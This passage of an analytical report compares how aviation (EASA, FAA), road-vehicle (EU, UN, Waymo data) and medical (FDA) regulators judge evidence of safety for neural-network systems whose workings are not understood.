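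mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, describes two ways to supervise such operations. In one, a distant person intervenes when the system raises an alert, which helps only if the system notices that something is wrong. In the other, an independent system does the supervising, much like a runtime guard.

The draft would also give credit for accidents that a system prevents. If a developer demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A traffic detector that spots aircraft the pilot would miss might then need level C instead of level B, which would bring it within the draft standard's cap. This may be a reasonable trade, but it would not make the detector fail less often. The developer would also need good evidence of the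 benefit, which is hard to get before the system enters service. The draft allows evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data.

Aviation authorities may publish guidance on advanced automation long before they approve it. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects no approvals at AI level 2 before 2035. He gives 2050 for systems that no human can override.

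### What EASA asks applicants to show

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for a generalisation bound. In its proposed rules, it emphasises data. EASA told Halldale that applicants will have to show that their training, validation and test data accurately represent operating conditions and that the data sets are independent of each other.

Under the June draft, the applicant also has to provide evidence that a system can handle situations it has not encountered before. If the system learned by trial and error, the applicant must also justify the choice of practice scenarios. According to mefby, EASA acknowledges that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, so the applicant instead declares the conditions in which the system will work and limits the uncertainty within them. EASA calls this declaration a "proxy" for tracing behaviour to requirements. It is weaker evidence, because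 a network can fail even when conditions are well within the declared range.

**Robustness.** The proposed rules cover disturbance tests like those in the 2024 paper, as well as inputs from outside the intended domain and performance that changes over time. Organisations would have to choose measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how they will detect data drift after deployment.

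**Explainability.** EASA says engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a technical account of how the network produces its results, while pilots need information they can use when they have to make a decision. An applicant might choose a network design that is easier to interpret, or produce maps showing which parts of an image influenced the output. Explainability is the closest EASA comes to requiring an understanding of the mechanism, but the requirement is flexible. If full insight into the network's logic isn't possible, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

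Explanations for pilots and safety limits serve different purposes. If a traffic detector shows where in the image it found another aircraft, the pilot can look there and check. The explanation doesn't help when the detector misses an aircraft, because there is no warning to explain.

EASA gives little guidance on methods, as Werner and colleagues found with operational design domains. It managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete methods for learning assurance. Until EASA settles on methods, applicants have to propose their own and persuade the agency that they are adequate. This makes the European approach more like the American one than it first appears.

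### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA agrees that existing methods are not enough. *Technical Discipline*, its July 2024 page about machine learning, states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency wants to learn from real projects before writing general rules.

The FAA published a roadmap in 2024, after technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023. The roadmap calls for using existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate. It limits early approvals to networks that no longer change after deployment, starting with narrow functions such as level D advice to pilots. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience at lower risk. Where existing methods don't work, the applicant and the FAA agree on a new one and record it in an issue paper for that project.

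In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained network that it wants applicants to set requirements for and then demonstrate:

- how closely the network's outputs match the expected ones in the data,
- what it does inside and outside its operational design domain,
- its expected error in use,
- the statistical confidence in its outputs,
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and
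- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The expected error concerns generalisation, and sensitivity to small changes concerns robustness. None of the six requires an explanation of how the network reaches its answers. The roadmap does expect applicants to show that people can understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, but the "or" means an opaque network could be acceptable if people oversee it.

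This focus on the finished network explains the FAA's main concern about ED-324/ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency thinks the draft emphasizes the development process too much and evaluating its product too little. The experiments with different random seeds support this concern, since the same process can produce networks that behave differently. EASA worries more about timing, because it wants to use the standard to support its own rules.

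Research for the FAA suggests that existing processes will need substantial changes. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, assesses methods for verifying learned components and for limiting the damage when they fail, including runtime guards and contingency plans. It concludes that safety-critical use requires "significant advancements" in assurance and certification, and recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. This goes further than the roadmap, which proposes new methods only where existing ones clearly fail.

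EASA's guidance tells developers early what to expect, but EASA has had few real products to test it on. The FAA tests its ideas on real products, but an agreement about one function may not help the next applicant. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses. They warn that if manufacturers have to certify the same component twice under different rules, the cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

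### Systems approved or under review

The FAA has approved a way for one neural network to meet its requirements. The network is part of Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It is small and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The function is level D because it only gives advice.

Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, the data and the training, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper, applicable to several equipment standards, that explains how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules. In Evans's *Certifying the Future* (2025), Kyle Ford of Collins says the company worked with the FAA for more than a year. The purpose was to test the certification path, not to add a new capability.

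Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see the project as a demonstration that authorities can certify machine learning under existing processes. This is true for an easy case, where a conventional algorithm can already calculate a good altitude and developers can check the network's answers against it. The limit for minor failures is also loose enough that testing can show the network meets it. Nobody has a similar reference algorithm for recognising signs or aircraft in camera images.

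Approvals in Europe seem to have taken longer than expected. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said its framework would allow a first certification at AI level 1 in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, 2024). Several manufacturers had applied. According to Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, the first uses would likely be systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. But EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, proposed rules and research among its recent work, and no approved airborne system.

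Other companies are developing more demanding functions. Joby Aviation uses machine learning for three parts of its automated flight system: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. In a demonstration, one of its aircraft stopped by itself for an unexpected object on a taxiway. At the panel Evans describes, Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, said that more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft had been flown to train a camera-based system for avoiding collisions. That is a large data set by aviation standards, but even if the developers had kept all of those encounters for testing and the system had missed none, the results would support only a claim that it misses no more than about one encounter in 5,700.

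### Objections from engineers and pilots

Some engineers see no reason to treat neural networks as a special case. On the same panel, Ford said that Collins verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby called machine learning just one way to implement a function. If they are right, a cap that applies only to learned components is too strict.

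Safety depends on behaviour, and for a level D function an authority can test behaviour well enough. But at level A, authorities don't judge even conventional software by behaviour alone, so judging a network that way would mean requiring less evidence for it than for conventional software.

Ford also stresses that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, but this doesn't show how it will handle new images. The panel's moderator, who spent 20 years certifying new technology at the FAA, said the challenge is to prove predictability rather than performance.

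Durand would like developers to be able to update trained networks periodically without full recertification. EASA would allow updates only through controlled and documented changes. EASA's caution seems justified, given how much retrained networks can differ.

The European Cockpit Association, which speaks for pilots, thinks authorities should be stricter. It told Halldale that black-box systems, whose processing people can't understand or track, are unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. It argued that calling a system AI doesn't justify a lower level of control or understanding. Taken literally, the association's position would exclude even the cruise-altitude network, which engineers can test thoroughly and pilots can ignore. This seems too strict for a function that can do so little harm.

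The association objects more strongly to giving AI systems authority, and warns against rules that could grant them even limited authority in safety-critical operations. EASA's proposed rules cover AI level 2, where the system can act and a person can override it. The override protects passengers only if the pilot notices a mistake in time, and the association points out that a system may give made-up answers outside its domain without telling the user. EASA itself warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An assessor who counts on the pilot to catch a network's errors therefore needs evidence about how reliably pilots do so. The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover human factors, and the committee's separate report on them is also still a draft.

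## What evidence do road-vehicle regulators accept?

EASA does not yet accept neural networks at the two strictest design assurance levels, but driverless taxis that use neural networks already carry passengers in several American cities. One reason is that road regulators compare an automated car with a human driver, while airliners are held to a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. American roads have recently had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in 3.6 million hours, a rate roughly 275 times the airliner limit. A large fleet can collect useful evidence about a rate that high within a few years.

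### Who judges the evidence

The other reason is that countries' laws differ on who must judge the evidence before a car goes on the road. The EU and Japan use type approval, in which an authority assesses a vehicle model before the maker may sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. Because these systems are complex, the maker has to supply documents as well as pass tests. The documents must show that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable conditions.

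The EU also caps registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the cap, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anything in their path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's way, for example behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp. An authority can test this task thoroughly because it is narrow and done at low speed, and the car can nearly always stop. But the maker specifies the smallest object, so a good assessor would check that it is smaller than a crawling toddler.

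In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. No independent body accepts the evidence before a car goes on sale, so this isn't certification in the usual sense. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that federal safety standards must be specific and objective, and that none yet covers automated driving. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, mostly acts after cars are on sale, by investigating crashes and seeking recalls. States can add their own conditions, such as the permit California requires.

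Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate step, in which the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, and a named company is responsible for how it drives. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

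### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum run by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) held two votes to adopt the same set of rules for self-driving cars under two agreements. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), members of the first agreement, from 1958, accept each other's approvals. The second, from 1998, includes the United States, China and Canada but has no such provision. Covington's blog post *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls the version under the 1998 agreement a non-binding template. Sidley, another law firm, thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy it into its own regulations.

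The 1958 version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July giving member countries six months to object to the draft, numbered 185. The draft becomes law at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take 13 of the 62 members, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

The rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. The maker must present a safety case, test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulator is credible. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the maker also needs an audited safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life.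 After the car goes on sale, the maker must monitor its performance, report safety problems to the authorities and ensure that each car records safety-relevant data.

The rules don't set a maximum failure rate. One requirement quoted by Sidley is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no maker could prove for city traffic. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach resembles AMLAS more than the FAA's table of limits. Whether a system is approved depends heavily on the reviewer, and under the 1958 agreement a lenient authority's approval is also valid in stricter countries.

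Manufacturers must show that an automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer can explain how it applies this comparison under the UN's draft guidance. It might use crash statistics for a chosen group of drivers, or a model of how a careful driver would behave in a given situation. Neither method is presumed to be better. Crash statistics reflect real outcomes but include few deaths. A behavioural model can cover rare situations, though it may be wrong about what a person could do.

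Authorities may have to start work before this guidance is final, because the forum will vote on it in March 2027 at the earliest (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). China is preparing more detailed national rules based on the UN text (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, supports the UN rules but says they aren't "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

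### The standards behind a safety case

A safety case for a driverless car has to address failures such as the neural network that processes its camera images not detecting a person in a wheelchair at dusk. It usually draws on several technical standards, which Salako and Muhammad summarise.

Under ISO 26262, the general standard for electronic systems in cars, engineers look for malfunctions, such as a damaged memory chip that corrupts a neural network's weights. ISO 21448 covers conditions that make a system behave dangerously even when every part works as designed, such as low light combined with an object that has an unusual outline. Engineers test the dangerous situations they know about and search for others. This suits a learned perception system well, because most of its mistakes are not malfunctions.

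ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. The developer must turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network and its data, then argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. In the example, a reviewer would want to know how many wheelchair users appear in the training images, in what light, and how the developer decided this was enough.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and pitfalls that the safety case must address, but doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. An assessor might ask whether the company considered wheelchair users, and which measurement in service would show whether the network often detects them late. Koopman's safety performance indicators are measurements of this kind.

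A developer can follow all four standards without explaining what individual weights do. The standards help reviewers find missing evidence, but they don't establish how often the network will fail to detect the wheelchair.

### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence from real driving comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo says its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

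Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA. It compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) lists files for a "dynamic benchmark", which adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, because some districts have far more crashes per mile than others. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so nobody has to judge who caused it.

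Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Dividing 841 by 0.82 gives about 1,026 expected crashes, which leaves about 185 for Waymo. The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | at least 80% |
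| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | at least 78% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | at least 87% |

The last column allows for chance in Waymo's own count but treats the human benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger. For example, human drivers don't report every minor crash, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. Underreporting affects serious crashes less. The benchmark for serious crashes would have to be more than seven times too high to account for the whole difference, which is hard to imagine.

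An earlier study, accepted by a scientific journal, covered 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by crash type. Waymo reports that the study found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. These results make it less likely that the overall figure hides poor performance in one common type of crash.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo's taxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports Waymo's reply that empty cars can still injure people outside, and that their airbags deploy even without passengers. The pedestrian figures support Waymo here, because having no passengers doesn't make a car less likely to injure a pedestrian.

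The group also points out that Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. Even 271 million miles is less than 0.01% of that, but the precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, not on the share of the nation's driving. The limited range of Waymo's driving conditions is a stronger objection. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The record therefore can't show how they would cope with a snow-covered country road.

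Waymo chose the methods and did the analysis, so independent replication would be valuable. The results are still good evidence that a system built around neural networks can injure fewer people than human drivers do, and obtaining them didn't require anyone to explain the networks' weights.

### What the record shows about deaths

At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same 271 million miles. By the 3/T rule, even no deaths over that distance would only just show that Waymo's cars are no worse than the national average.

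In 2025, at least two people died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In both crashes, another road user ran into the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault has to include these deaths. With two deaths, the upper limit on the death rate at 95% confidence rises to 6.3/T, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate. Measured by deaths, the data are consistent with Waymo's cars being anywhere from far safer than human drivers to no safer.

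Even this comparison is rough. The national rate includes fast rural roads, where Waymo has driven little. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles crashed, whereas Waymo's record would include a death even if its car was one of five involved. Leaving out crashes that others caused would be fair only if they were also left out of the human figures.

Waymo's fleet has two deaths on record. If there are no more, it would need to reach a total of about 570 million miles to show that it is no worse than the national average. At its reported pace of more than four million miles a week, that would take almost another year and a half. Showing that it is 100 times safer than average, as Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want, would take 27 billion miles without a death, or about 130 years at the same pace.

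An assessor can also use injury data to estimate the risk of deaths. Speeding and running red lights cause both, so a car with very few serious-injury crashes will probably have few fatal ones. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes the car has no rare and unusual failure that can kill people but seldom causes non-fatal injuries first.

### Failures that earlier evidence had missed

An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why that assumption matters. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

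Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reduce danger after a minor crash, but in this case it caused further injury because the car had misjudged the situation.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of such a crash over that distance was only 5% to 39%, so a clean record up to then was weak evidence that the problem didn't exist. Someone doing a hazard analysis might have found the problem before the cars had driven at all, by asking what would happen if a car pulled over with a person underneath.

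The case also showed that monitoring in service can fail when a company withholds information. Cruise didn't fully disclose the dragging to regulators at first, and California suspended its driverless permits. The company later admitted to submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation. The UN's requirement to record data and make it available to authorities would help in such a case only if investigators knew which recordings to request.

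Waymo's recalls show other gaps. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and the software wrongly predicted how it would move. The second car repeated the first car's mistake because they shared software, whereas one human driver's misjudgment doesn't cause the next driver's.

In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall because its cars had illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. A school district in Austin reported about twenty cases, some of them after Waymo updated the software to fix the problem. Apparently no child was hurt, so these mistakes wouldn't appear in the injury figures, but a safety performance indicator that counted illegal passes would have recorded them.

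### Does a software update reset the evidence?

In countries with type approval, a software update can reopen the approval. Under the EU rules, the maker assigns an identification number to the software that matters for the approval, so authorities can tell which version they assessed. In 2022, a UN working group held that a new version of such software needs approval if it is based on AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). American makers have no prior approval to renew, and they often carry out recalls through software updates.

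Under the 3/T rule, the count of miles restarts with each new version, which matters more for claims about deaths than for claims about serious injuries. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles. A new version therefore needs about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers, and the fleet drives that far in three and a half weeks. The 270 million miles needed to test the claim about deaths would take well over a year. A company that updates its software monthly could therefore renew its evidence on serious injuries for each version, but not its evidence on deaths.

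Waymo's record suggests that a full reset is too harsh. Its reported reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers was 92% after 170 million miles, 94% after 220 million and 95% after 271 million. If the human crash rate stayed about the same, these figures imply roughly three such crashes in the first 170 million miles and almost none in the next 100 million. Waymo's updates evidently didn't make the cars much worse on average.

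Carrying over all the old evidence to a new version would be too generous, though, as the school buses in Austin show. Old mileage counts only to the extent that there is reason to believe the new version is no worse. That reason has to come from other evidence, such as repeating past incidents in simulation or checking that the change affects only one function. A better understanding of the network would help in practice, because an engineer who knew what a change affected would know which evidence still applied.

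### Safer than which driver?

The EU's definition of unreasonable risk compares a driverless car with manual driving in general. The UN and British rules refer to a competent and careful driver, which is a stricter test. About three in ten American road deaths happen in crashes with a drunk driver. Leaving out those deaths lowers the national rate from 1.1 to about 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a car meets this lower rate would take about 390 million miles without a death, instead of 270 million.

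An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose a car prevented nine in ten of the crashes that human drivers cause but often failed to detect people in wheelchairs. Total injuries would fall, but wheelchair users would be in more danger than before, without having agreed to that trade-off. Few regulators would accept the car once they knew about the fault, particularly if the company could fix it.

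The case for using the average is that delay also causes deaths. If regulators had demanded proof about deaths before allowing driverless taxis, the taxis would not have driven the 271 million miles that supply the evidence. On Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same distance would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Not every taxi trip replaces a trip in another car, so the real benefit may be smaller, but it is probably substantial.

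Being safer on average than human drivers is therefore a reasonable condition for letting a fleet operate and grow, but it doesn't justify leaving a known hazard unfixed. American regulators already apply this distinction in recalls. Waymo had to correct how its cars behaved around school buses even though its injury record was far better than human drivers'.

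## What evidence do medical regulators and the EU AI Act accept?

Medicine offers the best precedent for approving something that nobody fully understands. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium as a treatment for mania in 1970, and researchers still don't know exactly how it works. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that their drugs are effective. Makers report what they know about how a drug works, but a drug with good trial results can be approved without a known mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses lithium and aspirin to argue that doctors shouldn't reject an accurate AI system merely because nobody can explain its answers.

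### What a drug trial shows and misses

In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients get the medicine and which get a placebo or the usual treatment. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a large difference in their health afterwards almost certainly comes from the medicine. Pitt, Zannad and colleagues tested the drug spironolactone this way on 1,663 people with severe heart failure and published the results in 1999. After two years on average, 46% of the placebo group had died, compared with 35% of the spironolactone group.

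A trial of this size can measure an average benefit and reveal common harms, but it can't rule out rare ones. About 820 people took spironolactone, and by the 3/N rule, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect as many as one patient in 270.

A trial can be too small to establish a rare harm, as happened with RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before its approval in 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another, compared with one of about 4,600 who got a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. Doctors reported more cases once the vaccine was in general use, and the maker withdrew it in 1999. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one in 10,000. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000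 infants.

Trials can also mislead doctors about patients unlike those who took part. Pitt and colleagues excluded people with poor kidney function or high potassium levels, both of which make spironolactone more dangerous. After they published, doctors in Ontario prescribed the drug far more widely, often to older and sicker people. In *Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004), Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues examined older heart failure patients in the province who were also taking another common heart drug. Hospital admissions for excess potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 patients in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001, and deaths linked to it rose from 0.3 to 2 per 1,000. This was a distribution shift, and the trial's result was correct for the people it studied.

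Knowledge of the mechanism could have prevented some of these deaths. Doctors already knew that spironolactone makes the kidneys retain potassium, so they had reason to expect trouble in patients with weak kidneys, even though the trial had included no such patients. Engineers rarely have a similar reason to expect that a neural network will fail on one kind of image and not another.

The precedent is also limited to fairly weak safety claims. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none suffers a particular harm, the evidence supports an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the risk of that harm, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a weak claim. Regulators often accept a risk of that size because the patient is already ill and the medicine will probably help. An airline passenger gets no comparable benefit from having a neural network steer the aircraft.

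Drug makers also know more about a medicine whose workings are unexplained than developers know about an unexplained network. They know the medicine's chemical structure, how the body clears it, and what high doses do to animals. A slightly larger dose usually has a slightly larger effect, whereas a network can give a completely different answer after a small change to an image.

### Licensing pilots and doctors

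Authorities also license pilots and doctors without anyone understanding how their brains work. Some argue that if a person can qualify by passing exams and gaining supervised experience, it is inconsistent to refuse to certify a neural network that does better on the same tasks.

Test results alone can't justify a pilot's licence either. An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience. By the 3/T rule, 1,500 hours without an accident support an upper limit of only one accident per 500 hours, which is far too high a rate for an airliner. The licensing authority therefore has to base its confidence mostly on other evidence.

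Much of the evidence that a pilot is safe comes from the record of other people. Millions of pilots have gone through similar training, and examiners know from long experience which weaknesses a flight test exposes. They also know enough about people in general to assume that a candidate who recognises a dry runway will recognise a wet one, so they don't need to test this separately. They would need to test a neural network on both, because it might recognise only the dry one.

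People also differ from one another, so they don't all share a blind spot as Waymo's cars did. A confused pilot can ask for help, though people don't always notice when they are wrong. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit and retest them regularly rather than relying on the license alone.

These replies explain why an examiner can learn more about a person from a flight test than an engineer could learn about a network from the same test. They don't show that confidence requires understanding. Nobody derived the safety of pilots from neuroscience, and a long record could in principle justify trust in a family of networks too. The comparison is most useful where a network takes over a task that people now perform with a measurable error rate, because the authority can compare the network's error rate with theirs. It is less useful for functions such as elevator control, where conventional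 software already meets a much stricter limit than any person could.

### How the FDA clears AI devices

Medical software that reads scans or makes diagnoses generally counts as a medical device, and the FDA reviews it before sale. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. IntuitionLabs notes that the list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the authorised devices used generative AI or a large language model as of September.

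Under the usual route, 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make it less safe or effective. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list came through this route. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and later products can then claim equivalence to it. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

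A 510(k) submission often contains no study of patients treated with the device's help. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), Windecker, Baj and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 AI devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. The summaries described only 41 of these studies as prospective, meaning that researchers recruited patients before testing the device on them, and 12 as randomised. At most 6% of the 903 devices therefore had a study described as prospective or randomised. The true share may be higher, because many summaries didn't give the study's design.

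Most of the studies with a stated design were retrospective, meaning the maker ran the device on stored records. This is a reasonable way to test whether software finds a bleed on a brain scan. But stored records may not include blurred scans that the hospital threw away, and they can't show whether doctors will act on the device's answer. The FDA told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that it evaluates whether studies were suitably diverse (*FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*). Windecker and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the clinical studies gave results separately for men and women. The FDA may have seen data that the summaries leave out, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device can't see that data.

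### The 2018 retinopathy trial

One of the best studies of an AI device tested IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. Without a doctor interpreting the pictures, the software refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before. An independent reading centre judged each patient from more detailed images taken by professional photographers. The developers had fixed the software before the trial began. Abràmoff and colleagues had decided in advance that the system should detect at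 least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and clear at least 82.5% of the others.

The main analysis covered 819 patients:

| | IDx-DR referred the patient | IDx-DR did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198 patients) | 173 | 25 |
| No disease or mild disease (621 patients) | 65 | 556 |

The system therefore detected 87.4% of the patients who needed a specialist and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. Both figures met the targets, and the FDA authorised the system in April 2018 through the De Novo route. Because only 198 patients had the disease, the true detection rate could be from about 82% to 91%.

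A miss rate of one in eight would be unacceptable in an aircraft system. It can be acceptable in screening for diabetic eye disease because the disease usually develops slowly, patients should be tested again within a year, and many people with diabetes don't get their eyes examined at all. If misses in successive years were independent, only 1.6% of sick patients would be missed twice. But the same software would be used on the same eyes, so the real figure is probably higher.

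The FDA also authorised IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or older without previously diagnosed retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The camera restriction guards against the problem D'Amour and colleagues found when they tested a similar system on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. The developers also had some knowledge of the mechanism, because IDx-DR combines the results of separate detectors for signs that eye doctors already look for, such as small haemorrhages. An engineer can check each detector but cannot explain every weight in it. The FDA nevertheless based its decision mainly on the trial, so a completely opaque network with the same results would have had a strong case for authorisation.

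### Planned changes to a model

Strictly speaking, retraining a network creates a new device. Repeating a 900-patient trial for every update would be impractical, so in 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

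Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants it to work with a second camera model. Its plan might say that it will retrain the network on images from that camera, test the new version on 200 patients with known disease, and release it only if it detects the disease in at least 85% of them. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. A change that gives the device a new purpose, such as looking for glaucoma, would still require a new submission.

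This is a sensible compromise between collecting all the evidence again and trusting every update, but it depends on the quality of the test. With 200 diseased patients, chance alone commonly shifts the measured detection rate by two or three percentage points, so a slightly worse version could pass. Several such updates could add up to a serious decline. A careful reviewer would therefore require the maker to compare each version with the original, on test images the developers haven't already used to improve the network.

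### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

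In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

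Some of the gap came from how each side measured performance. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the sepsis had begun. Epic objected that the hospital should have tuned the model to its own patients first. The original figures were still inadequate, because a hospital that bought the model needed to know how well it would predict real sepsis among its own patients.

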